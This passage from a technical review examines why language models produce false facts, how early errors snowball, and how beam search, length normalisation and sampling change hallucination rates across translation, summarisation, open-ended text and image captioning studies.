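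Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the terms are defined. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four tests. The multiple-choice results still support the distinction, because models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

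This complicates the explanation that models invent facts because they lack the knowledge. That explanation still fits the birthday of an obscure person, which may appear once in the training text or never. For facts that are on Wikipedia, the strongest models more often have the information but write something else. Partial or missing answers made up less than 5% of the responses, so a failure to recall usually produced a wrong answer. The prompts asked for only a short answer, which probably discouraged the models from expressing doubt.

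### Defending an early mistake

A false answer can lead to further false statements in its support. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this in GPT-4 and ChatGPT with three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The answer was always yes.
- Whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The answer was always no.
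- Whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights. The answer was always no.

The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Checking whether a number is prime takes several steps, which a model can't complete while computing a single token, so this first token was often a guess that the explanation then had to fit. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

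They repeated this check for every wrong answer, asking the model about its own false claim in a new conversation. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions. "Rejected" is the share of wrong answers whose supporting claim the model then identified as false.

| Temperature | ChatGPT, wrong | ChatGPT, rejected | GPT-4, wrong | GPT-4, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
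| 0.6 | 58.5% | 66.8% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 66.8% | 81.7% | 84.9% |

The error rates are weak evidence of how well the models handle such questions in general. Every question in a set had the same answer, so a model with a slight bias towards the other answer would get most of the set wrong. This may be why GPT-4 did worse than the older model. The rejection rates may also be too high as a measure of knowledge, because a model biased towards "No" would reject false claims without recognising the mistake.

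The answers to the senator questions most resemble the usual kind of invented fact. GPT-4 wrongly answered "Yes" to 87% of these questions. In one case, it supported its answer by claiming that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. Asked separately, it correctly said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College, so it could produce the right fact, but not after answering "Yes", which required a false one.

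Zhang and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and had earlier linked it to invented content in machine translation. In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues also list over-commitment to earlier mistakes as one cause of hallucination.

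### Evidence from newer models

Later studies find related effects, though the ones described here don't repeat the test of asking a model to check its own false claims. Chakrabarti split long answers into separate claims and had Claude check each one on the web. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one. The ratio of the two risks rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Under greedy decoding, the ratio also stayed above 1 and rose with model size.

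Part of that rise comes from a mathematical limit on the smallest model's ratio. In that model, 74% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 29%. Multiplying these percentages by the ratios gives the risk that a claim following an unsupported one is also unsupported, which was about 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the larger one. Despite the paper's title, the larger model was more reliable after both supported and unsupported claims.

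Neighbouring claims are also often about the same subject. If a model has little information about a scientist's childhood, it will probably get several claims about it wrong, whether or not one error causes the next. Chakrabarti tried to account for this by studying only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can cover subjects of varying difficulty.

When a model makes unsupported claims in a row, the later ones look more certain than the first. Their semantic entropy was about 30% lower, so a detector based on uncertainty would be more likely to miss them.

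*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models respond to errors in the user's text. The benchmark adds either true or false background information to 460 questions in science and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false information than with the true information. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models seldom both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. The drop probably overstates the harm from false information, since the true information may have raised accuracy. The benchmark also measures how much models rely on a user's text, which may differ from their tendency to stick to an answer they have already given.

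Many current chat models reason at length before they answer, which could prevent snowballing or create more chances for it. Zhang and colleagues found early evidence that such reasoning helps. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Both models got every senator question right. But in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, the reasoning still contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately.

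Reasoning also helps with recall. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning could not produce directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests this happens because writing down related facts can lead the model to the one it needs, and because the extra tokens give it more computation. But it also found that an invented fact in the reasoning made the final answer less likely to be correct. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which earlier reasoning leads a model to misstate a fact it has learned. On balance, reasoning improves factual accuracy, but a model can still build on its own mistakes.

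### Getting out of an early mistake

Raising the temperature made almost no difference in the yes/no experiment, as the table shows. Zhang and colleagues argue, but did not test, that top-k and top-p would not help either, because both methods remove unlikely tokens and so make an immediate "Yes" or "No" even more probable.

Asking the model to check its work only partly helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines long tasks with many simple steps, where models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context. Prompting the models to verify earlier steps did not fully remove this effect. Deleting older steps from the context worked better, but that is possible only when later steps don't depend on them, and the later parts of an essay about an architect's life usually depend on the earlier ones.

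Chakrabarti reduced later errors more directly by adjusting the model's probabilities using a stronger model. The best settings lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method holds the average disagreement between the two models constant, which is meant to keep the stronger model's knowledge from affecting the result. But it still suppresses tokens to which the stronger model assigns exceptionally low probability, and some of those are presumably false details. The experiment therefore shows that changing which tokens are chosen can prevent many later errors, but it doesn't prove that the first error caused them.

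Zhang and colleagues propose beam search as another remedy. It could keep one text that begins with "Yes" and another that begins with "No", and choose between them only after generating an explanation for each. They couldn't test this because OpenAI's API did not offer beam search. It would work only if the true answer and its explanation had a higher total probability than the false answer and its explanation, but a fluent false explanation can be very probable.

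## How beam search weighs an uncertain fact

Beam search can abandon a text that began well and return a different one, which greedy decoding and sampling cannot do, so Zhang and colleagues hoped it could drop a "Yes" that a model had given too early. But beam search compares texts only by their probability, and an uncertain fact lowers the probability of every text that includes it. Depending on the alternatives, this can lead the search towards or away from an invented fact.

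### The algorithm step by step

Beam search repeats three operations, which Stahlberg and Byrne give as pseudocode:

1. The program extends each partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this makes 160,000 candidates.
2. It scores each candidate by adding the logarithm of the new token's probability to the score of the text it extends.
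3. It keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest for good.

The score is therefore the logarithm of the text's total probability. It is negative, so it is often easier to flip the sign and use the negative log-probability, as Shaham and Levy (2021) do in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* A token with probability $p$ adds $-\ln p$ to this total, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 nats and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

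A text is complete once the model adds a token that marks the end. The program stops extending it but leaves it in the beam, where it competes with the unfinished texts. Stahlberg and Byrne's version ends the search when the best text in the beam is complete, because extra tokens can only worsen a text's score and so no unfinished text could overtake it. Shaham and Levy's version continues until all $k$ texts are complete. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes three stopping rules, and the choice between them can affect the result.

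Beam search cannot recover a candidate it has pruned, so it can miss the most probable text. *BEAR* (2026) examines systems that recommend products by having a language model generate their names. With a beam width of 10, the search pruned most of the relevant items whose total probability would have ranked them near the top.

### What an uncertain step costs

Suppose a model has to write a birthday it doesn't know, and 365 dates of one token each are equally likely. Any date lowers the text's log-probability by ln 365, or 5.90 nats, as much as 115 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. This doesn't affect greedy decoding or sampling, because by then they are choosing only among dates. Beam search may still have a text in the beam that contains no date, and that text avoids the reduction.

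When the options are equally likely, the penalty for choosing any of them (its negative log-probability) equals the entropy of the step. Otherwise, the penalty for the most likely token is smaller than the entropy. In the Bank of Canada example, the entropy was 0.90, but the penalty for "raise" was only 0.51. A high-entropy step therefore imposes a large penalty on the search only if no token is much more likely than the others.

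Like entropy, the penalty in beam search is the same whether the model is uncertain because several wordings would fit or because it lacks a fact. Two constructed examples show how much this matters.

### Example A: search avoids an invented date

Suppose a user asks for an obscure man's birthday. The model gives a probability of 0.8 to an answer that begins "He was born on" and 0.2 to "I don't know." After "on", it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every other token has probability 1.

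Greedy decoding starts with "He" and then has to name a date, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Sampling names a date 80% of the time. After four tokens, a beam of two holds both "He was born on", with a probability of 0.8, and "I don't know.", with 0.2. At the next step, the first splits into 365 dated continuations with a probability of about 0.0022 each. "I don't know." is already complete and about 90 times as probable as any of them, so the search returns it.

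The same search would give a date that the model knew. If $a$ is the probability of the abstention and $q$ is the probability of the likeliest date after "on", the dated text wins when

$$(1-a)\,q>a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. For a calibrated model, that would be the best threshold on a test that subtracted a third of a point for each wrong answer. But nobody chose this threshold. If the abstention had a probability of 0.01, the threshold would be about 1%, and the search would give a date with only a 2% chance of being right.

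The example also assumes that the abstention stays in the beam after the first step and that it has a standard wording. If the model split the 0.8 equally between "He" and "The", each would have 0.4, and a beam of two would discard "I" at 0.2. If the model spread the 0.2 evenly over 100 ways of admitting ignorance, each would have a probability of 0.0020, slightly less than that of a single date. Chat models can express doubt in many ways, so Example A is probably too favourable to search.

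### How length normalisation can restore the date

Example A scores texts by raw probability, but most implementations correct for length. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists three common corrections to the score $s$ of a text of $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{s}{m},\qquad \frac{s}{(5+m)^{\alpha}/(5+1)^{\alpha}},\qquad s+\gamma m$$

The first gives the average log-probability per token. The second comes from Google's translation system, and its $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The third adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every token.

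Now suppose that the dated answer in Example A continues to 20 tokens, perhaps by adding the man's full name and occupation, and that every token after the date is certain. The abstention still has four. (The counts leave out the end token.)

| Scoring rule | Dated answer | Abstention | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −6.12 | −1.61 | Abstention |
| Average per token | −0.31 | −0.40 | Dated answer |
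| Google's formula, α = 1 | −1.47 | −1.07 | Abstention |
| Reward of 0.3 per token | −0.12 | −0.41 | Dated answer |

Averaging reverses the result because it spreads the date's low log-probability over 20 tokens. The dated answer scores higher if it has at least 16 tokens. At 20 tokens, it would still score slightly higher if each of the 18 tokens other than the opening and the date had a probability of 0.9. A reward per token reverses the result when it exceeds 0.28. Google's formula doesn't reverse it at any $\alpha$ up to 1, because adding 5 to both lengths brings their ratio closer to 1.

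The stopping rule also matters. Immediately after the date, the dated text has an average of −1.22, well behind the abstention, and it can overtake the abstention only if the search continues long enough.

Beam search commonly averages a candidate's log-probability over its length. The beam search documentation for vLLM, a program that runs open-weight models, shows a scoring function that divides by the full length by default. Someone who turns on beam search to reduce invented facts may therefore get a scoring rule that favours a long answer containing a guess over a short "I don't know".

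The corrections exist because they help in translation, where a very short output has usually left something out. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that length normalisation, combined with a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated, raised the score for overlap with human translations from 30.3 to 31.4. Normalisation reduces the bias towards short outputs but doesn't remove it. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) describes an Azerbaijani–English test in which human translations averaged 15.5 tokens, while beam search averaged 14.5 with normalisation and 13.6 without. But four tokens may be the right length when the model can't answer a question.

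### Example B: search finds a false answer

Suppose someone asks who designed a minor railway bridge. The true answer is the town's engineer, which the model can phrase in several ways. The most likely phrasing has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The false answer is "Isambard Kingdom Brunel", a famous Victorian engineer, and it also has four tokens. The first has a probability of only 0.1, but once the model has generated it, the other three have probabilities of 0.95 each. All other first tokens have probabilities below 0.1, and all other later tokens have probabilities of at most 0.1. The table shows the total probability of each answer after each token.

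| Tokens so far | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.086 |

Greedy decoding picks the first token of the true answer and continues from there. A beam of two also keeps the false answer, Brunel. At the second token, the closest competitor for Brunel's place in the beam is another phrasing that starts with the same token as the true answer. Its probability is at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, less than Brunel's 0.095. By the fourth token, Brunel is more probable than the true answer, so the search returns it. Length normalisation makes no difference because both answers have four tokens.

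If every continuation of the true answer's first token is a different phrasing of the truth, the truth has a total probability of 0.6, and sampling would be right 60% of the time. Beam search picks the false answer only because that answer has one fixed form. This is the same problem as in the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, but over several tokens.

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found this pattern in practice. Across three text-generation tasks, widening the beam produced more texts with a very unlikely token near the start, followed by likely ones. These texts tended to score worse than less probable texts without the pattern. When Cohen and Beck barred the search from taking tokens that were much less likely than the most likely one, wide beams no longer reduced quality. However, they measured general quality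 and did not count false statements.

Such a limit could also prevent an abstention. In Example B, the log probability of the false answer's first token is 1.79 nats below that of the best token. In Example A, the abstention's first token is 1.39 nats below the best. A limit of 1.5 nats would give the right result in both cases. But if the abstention in Example A had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the difference would be 2.20 nats, and the limit would exclude it.

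Whether search helps therefore depends on the alternatives to the uncertain text. In Example A, the high-probability alternative is an abstention, though it could also be a vaguer sentence that leaves out the date. In Example B, it is a familiar falsehood.

### When the most probable text is a poor one

A wider beam finds more probable texts, so it would always help if probability were a good guide to quality. Shaham and Levy tested beam widths from 1 to 320 without length normalisation. The table gives their scores for overlap with human-written translations and summaries. The two tasks are scored on different scales.

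| Beam width | English–French translation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| 80 | 38.7 | 35.7 |
| 320 | 11.8 | 28.1 |

They also tried widening the beam only when the probability was spread over many candidates. In the 385 translations that used the extra width, the score was 32.2, compared with 32.9 for a fixed width of five. In Example A, extra width at the date would only keep more dates.

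The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found are the extreme case. They identified the most probable translations with an exact search, which explores one continuation at a time and drops a partial translation once its score falls below that of the best complete one so far. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences with a width of 10 and for 53.6% with a width of 100. Missing it usually gave a better translation, because the most probable one was often empty, and almost always empty for sources longer than 40 tokens.

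Length normalisation raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4 on about half of the test sentences, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne still regard normalisation as a workaround for a faulty model, because the model should not have favoured the short texts.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model could have this problem. For example, a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, while only one training example in a trillion contains one of ten useless texts instead. Each good abstract would then be so improbable that the most probable text would be a useless one. Sampling would produce a useless text about once in a trillion attempts, but exact search would produce one every time.

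They also describe a case in which search does better. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with a probability of 0.1, a sample will contain ten errors on average, but the most probable story will contain none. Search removes errors that take many different forms, each improbable, such as scattered guesses at a date. It favors errors that always take the same form, such as a commonly repeated falsehood.

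Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable reply from LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, to each of 1,000 prompts. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, so the problem may be milder for short factual questions than for essays.

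Repetitive text can also be probable but poor. Holtzman and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it, so a loop becomes more likely to continue the longer it runs. With a beam width of 32, the unicorn story turned into endless repetitions of the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, the model stopped without writing anything. As with greedy decoding, such output can lower a count of invented facts without adding to the model's knowledge.

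In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) object to the goal of finding the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models trained on German, Nepali and Sinhala paired with English. On sentences like those in the training data, the samples together covered an average of 16% to 58% of the probability, depending on the languages. On Nepali and Sinhala tests from outside the training domain, they covered less than 1%, and included the beam search translation for only 5% to 8% of sentences. Empty translations, when they appeared at all, occurred about once in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation represents so little of what the model has learned that it is almost arbitrary.

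That is a good reason to distrust exact search, but a weaker reason to distrust a narrow beam. Any particular long text is improbable, even a good one. Beam search also scored at least as well as the average random sample in all of Eikema and Aziz's tests. They propose choosing the sample most similar to the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Their measurements also suggest that Example B is most likely on unfamiliar material, where the model spread its probability most thinly over reasonable texts. The thinner the spread, the less probability a stock phrase needs to rank above them all. The model is also least likely to have learned the right answer on such material.

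Narrow beams may work well because they favor text that spreads information evenly, rather than because they find probable text. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) links beam search to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information this way. A preference for evenness would count against both errors in the examples. The invented date has 5.90 nats on one token, and the Brunel answer has 2.30 on its first token and 0.05 on each of the rest. The true answer about the bridge is more even, with between 0.51 and 0.69 nats on every token.

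### Where beam search is used in 2026

Chat models now rarely use beam search. Aboulalaâ attributes its decline in conversation to the bland, repetitive text it produces. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, likewise consider it better suited to translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, than to dialogue. It is also slow, since the model has to process every text in the beam, and it fits badly with chat services that display words as the model produces them, because they can't safely display a word until every text left in the beam contains it.

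People who run open-weight models can still turn on beam search. Hugging Face's library uses greedy decoding by default, and setting the number of beams above 1 changes this. Beam search also remains common where a language model produces something other than prose. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes retrieval systems in which the model generates an item's identification code. All the codes have the same length, so the search has no bias towards short outputs.

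In work on reasoning models, "beam search" often refers to a different method. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a search over reasoning steps, in which a separate verifier evaluates each step and the program discards those rated weak. A verifier that detects a false statement could reject it even if the model gives it a high probability, whereas ordinary beam search uses only the model's own probabilities.

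## What experiments with beam search found

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether beam search makes invented facts more common, as the two worked examples would suggest. In open-ended text and some news summaries, beam search made unsupported statements rarer. In translation outside the model's training domain, it made them more common, and wider beams increased them further. Most of these experiments used small models without instruction tuning. The few on instruction-tuned models found small differences in both directions.

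Beam search is most usefully compared with greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of one, so any difference between them comes from the wider search. A comparison with sampling also includes the effect of removing randomness.

### Open-ended text checked against Wikipedia

In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They gave the models the title and first sentence of some of the most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and had them continue each article. An automatic fact-checker compared the first five sentences of each continuation with Wikipedia and labelled them as supported, refuted or impossible to check.

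The table gives the results for the largest model. Beam search used a width of 15, top-p used $p=0.4$ and top-k used $k=2$, so the sampling was only mildly random. Two supported sentences count as distinct if different evidence from Wikipedia supports them.

| Text | Supported, of checkable sentences | Supported, of all sentences | Distinct and supported, of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 84.5% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
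| Greedy | 78.7% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| Top-p | 70.8% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Top-k | 70.2% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia itself | 93.0% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Beam search had the highest share of supported sentences, but its output was also the most repetitive. Not counting repeats, every decoding rule produced about 0.6 supported sentences per five. Search did not produce more true statements, so any real benefit had to come from producing fewer false ones.

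The automatic checker caught only 6% of the sentences that people judged false, so Massarelli and colleagues had people grade the continuations of 200 prompts. The graders found support in Wikipedia for 64.6% of the checkable sentences produced with beam search, 42.2% with greedy decoding and 41.4% with top-k, a mild form of sampling. Greedy decoding did hardly better than top-k, which suggests that the improvement under beam search came from the search itself.

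Judging by the human grades, beam search produced about as many distinct supported sentences as top-k and greedy decoding, but fewer than half as many distinct false ones. Distinct supported sentences made up 20% of all sentences under both beam search and top-k, and 18% under greedy decoding. The paper's averages imply that distinct false sentences made up roughly 11% under beam search, 29% under top-k and 25% under greedy decoding.

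Some of this advantage may come from copying the prompt, since the prompt is a Wikipedia sentence and a continuation that repeats it counts as supported. One sample in the paper repeats the opening sentence about Princess Margaret again and again. Measurements on the smallest model also fit this explanation. Beam search's sentences contained more names than greedy decoding's (3.1 per sentence against 2.0), and their vocabulary overlapped about twice as much with the Wikipedia article.

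Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Human graders marked 39% of beam search's sentences as repetitions, but also 36% of greedy decoding's. When the researchers barred beam search from repeating any sequence of 20 tokens, the share of its checkable sentences that were supported fell only to 56.9%, still well above greedy decoding's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because beam search often still repeated the same content with a few words changed.

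Massarelli and colleagues also combined the two approaches in a method they call delayed beam search, which samples the first token of each sentence from the 100 most likely and completes the sentence with beam search. The text was less repetitive, and distinct supported sentences rose to 23%. But distinct false sentences also rose, to an estimated 23%, nearly as high as with greedy decoding. One random token per sentence was apparently enough to lead the model to subjects it had learned less about, although the narrower beam, of width six, may also have contributed.

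### News summaries

Summarisation can test faithfulness because a summary can be checked against its source. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared decoding rules on two standard collections of news articles. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with summaries of several sentences, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The researchers used BART, a summarisation model with 406 million parameters, and set the beam width to 10 for beam search and top-p to 0.9 for sampling.

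One of their automatic measures, DAE, checks the grammatical relations between words in a summary sentence and counts the sentence as wrong if one or more of those relations lack support in the article. People also graded 200 summaries from each collection under each rule.

| Collection and measure | Greedy | Beam search | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, DAE errors | 8.2% | 3.3% | 21.6% |
| CNN/DM, free of errors according to people | 92.5% | 98.0% | 81.5% |
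| XSum, DAE errors | 65.4% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| XSum, free of errors according to people | 45.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |

Beam search reduced errors on CNN/DM. People found errors in 4 of its 200 summaries, compared with 15 for greedy decoding. Even a narrow beam gave much of the benefit, with a DAE error rate of 5.8% at a width of two and 4.1% at four.

A further test suggests that beam search did not achieve this by leaving out difficult content. People chose the most and least informative of five summaries of each article. On CNN/DM, they rated the beam search summary most informative more often than least informative, and the reverse was true of the greedy summary.

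On XSum, beam search made almost no difference. It lowered the DAE error rate by two points, but people found three more faulty summaries than with greedy decoding, a difference well within chance. Greedy decoding also scored slightly better on FactCC, another automatic measure. The results were similar for PEGASUS, a second summarisation model.

The training data probably explains the contrast. CNN/DM summaries stay close to the wording of the article, so a highly probable summary is often one that copies it. But an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that more than 70% of the human-written summaries in XSum contain details the article does not support. A model trained on them learns that such details are probable, so a search for probable text does not exclude them.

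BART's top-p result on XSum looks unreliable. Its DAE error rate was 76.1% at $p=0.1$ and 76.2% at $p=0.9$. Top-p at 0.1 is almost the same as greedy decoding, so its error rate should have been close to the 65.4% measured for greedy decoding. The $p$ setting may not have taken effect. With PEGASUS, the error rate rose from 68.3% to 76.2% over the same range, as expected, so the conclusion that sampling harms faithfulness still holds.

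### Translation outside the training domain

The main evidence against search comes from translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on legal text, information technology text, film subtitles and the Koran. Graders counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

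In one example, a verse from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines," which is typical of medicine leaflets and keeps little of the original beyond "not".

The table shows how often this happened at different beam widths. Label smoothing adjusts training to discourage a model from becoming too certain. Minimum risk training is a further training stage that Wang and Sennrich tested as a remedy.

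| Training | Width 1 (greedy) | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, plus minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |
| Standard, without label smoothing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, plus minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |

In the standard system with label smoothing, the hallucination rate rose from 27% to 39%. Graders checked 200 translations at the narrowest and widest beam settings, so the 12-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Either 6-point step alone could be, but the rate rose at both steps in all four systems.

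A developer who looked only at a standard quality score, which measures overlap with human translations, could miss the problem. As the beam width went from one to four, hallucinations increased but the score still rose from 10.6 to 11.2. It fell to 9.4 only at a width of 50. All these scores are very low, whereas on medical text the same system scored 58.9 and hallucinated in only 1% of translations at a width of four (2% without label smoothing).

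### How an unrelated sentence overtakes the right one

To find the cause, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the system gave to correct translations with those it gave to unrelated sentences of the same length from the medical text. Outside the training domain, the correct translations were clearly more probable only in the first few tokens. After that, the system gave tokens in both about the same probability on average.

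This matters because beam search compares total probabilities. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of the $t$-th token in the correct and the unrelated sentence, the lead of the correct one is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{unrelated})}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Suppose the correct translation is 20 times as probable as an unrelated sentence after three tokens, a lead of 3.0 nats. If the later terms average zero, an ordinary unrelated sentence never makes up the difference. But a stock phrase is more predictable. If its next 12 tokens have probabilities of 0.78 each, compared with 0.60 for those of the correct translation, it gains 3.1 nats and becomes the more probable output.

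A stock phrase can be chosen only if it is still in the beam when its predictable part begins. Greedy decoding discards it at the first token unless that token is the most likely one. A beam of 50 has room for many low-probability beginnings, so the phrase is more likely to stay in the beam long enough. This is the same process as in the Brunel example, and a clear case of the danger Lamba and colleagues describe, in which search entrenches text that is probable but false.

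On medical text, the system gave the first tokens of the correct translation a much larger probability advantage, so an unrelated sentence would rarely stay in the beam or catch up. But Wang and Sennrich did not report hallucination rates on medical text at beam widths of 1 and 50, so the claim that wide beams are much safer within the training domain rests on these probabilities and a low hallucination rate at one width.

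### Exposure bias and minimum risk training

Wang and Sennrich attribute the pattern partly to exposure bias, the mismatch between training, where the system continues human text, and use, where it continues its own. Because the earlier words are always correct in training, the system can learn to rely heavily on them and too little on the source. For example, after "Do not drive", the words "or use machines" are very likely regardless of the German sentence.

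Minimum risk training exposes the system to its own output. For each source sentence $x$, the program samples a few translations (four in this experiment) and compares each one with the human translation $y$. It then adjusts the system to reduce the average error

$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)}\tilde P(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of sampled translations, $\tilde P$ is the system's probability for each one, rescaled to sum to 1 over the set, and $\Delta$ is its error. The error here is 1 minus a score for overlap with the human translation. A fluent but unrelated translation has a high error, so training makes it less probable as a whole.

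With a beam width of four, minimum risk training lowered hallucinations from 33% to 26% with label smoothing and from 35% to 29% without it. A general improvement in quality doesn't seem to explain the drop. Label smoothing alone raised the quality score by 1.5 points and lowered hallucinations by 2 percentage points, whereas minimum risk training alone raised the score by only 0.5 points and lowered hallucinations by 6 percentage points. Minimum risk training also increased the advantage of correct translations over unrelated sentences in the later tokens, as the theory predicts.

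Some of the reduction may come from the definition of a hallucination. After minimum risk training, the system translated the verse about deniers as "Do not apply to dleugner", a garbled attempt at the German word. A grader who judges this not fluent won't count it as a hallucination, even though it is wrong. Wang and Sennrich consider such an error better than a complete hallucination because the output is at least an attempt to translate the source sentence.

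Minimum risk training lowered the rate of hallucination at every beam width, but it didn't consistently slow the rise as the beam widened. Wang and Sennrich point out that, with label smoothing, the training reduced the relative increase in hallucinations between widths 1 and 50 from 44% to 33%. Without label smoothing, their table shows an increase of 32% before minimum risk training and 38% after it.

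Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found a compatible result for general quality but did not measure hallucinations. They trained a system on one collection of texts and tested it on another. Widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the quality score from 20.35 to 20.10, but caused no loss after minimum risk training on the second collection. Even before that training, the loss was far smaller than in Wang and Sennrich's experiment, so the harm from wide beams probably depends on how unfamiliar the text is.

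These results are somewhat relevant to chat models because post-training often rewards or penalises complete answers that the model generated itself. This may reduce exposure bias in a similar way, but neither study tested a chat model.

### Image captions

In image captioning, researchers can count invented objects automatically by comparing the caption with a list of what the picture contains. Fieback and colleagues asked two models to describe all the objects in each picture.

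| Model and rule | Objects named per picture | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, top-p | 5.6 | 10.4% |
| InstructBLIP, beam search | 5.1 | 7.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, top-p | 6.9 | 30.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl, beam search | 6.7 | 25.3% |

Beam search reduced the share of invented objects in both models. The figures imply that in InstructBLIP, invented objects fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 per picture, but real ones also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7. In mPLUG-Owl, invented objects fell from about 2.1 to 1.7 per picture, while real ones rose slightly. Fieback and colleagues did not test greedy decoding, so the improvement may come from removing randomness.

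*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) reports a different result from a comparison with greedy decoding. Switching LLaVA-1.5-7B from greedy decoding to a beam width of five raised the share of captions with at least one invented object from 50.0% to 53.8%. If the comparison used the same 500 pictures as the paper's main tests, the increase is 19 captions and could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that beam search reduces invented objects.

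Their other experiments suggest why search might not help. When the researchers asked models separately whether an object was in the picture, the models said no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented, but beam search doesn't use this information.

The choice between greedy decoding and beam search may hardly matter for short answers about pictures, because search has almost nothing to compare when the answer is a single word. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports identical total scores for greedy decoding and beam search with a width of two on MME, a set of yes/no questions. Top-p sampling scored about 1% higher.

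### Tests on instruction-tuned models

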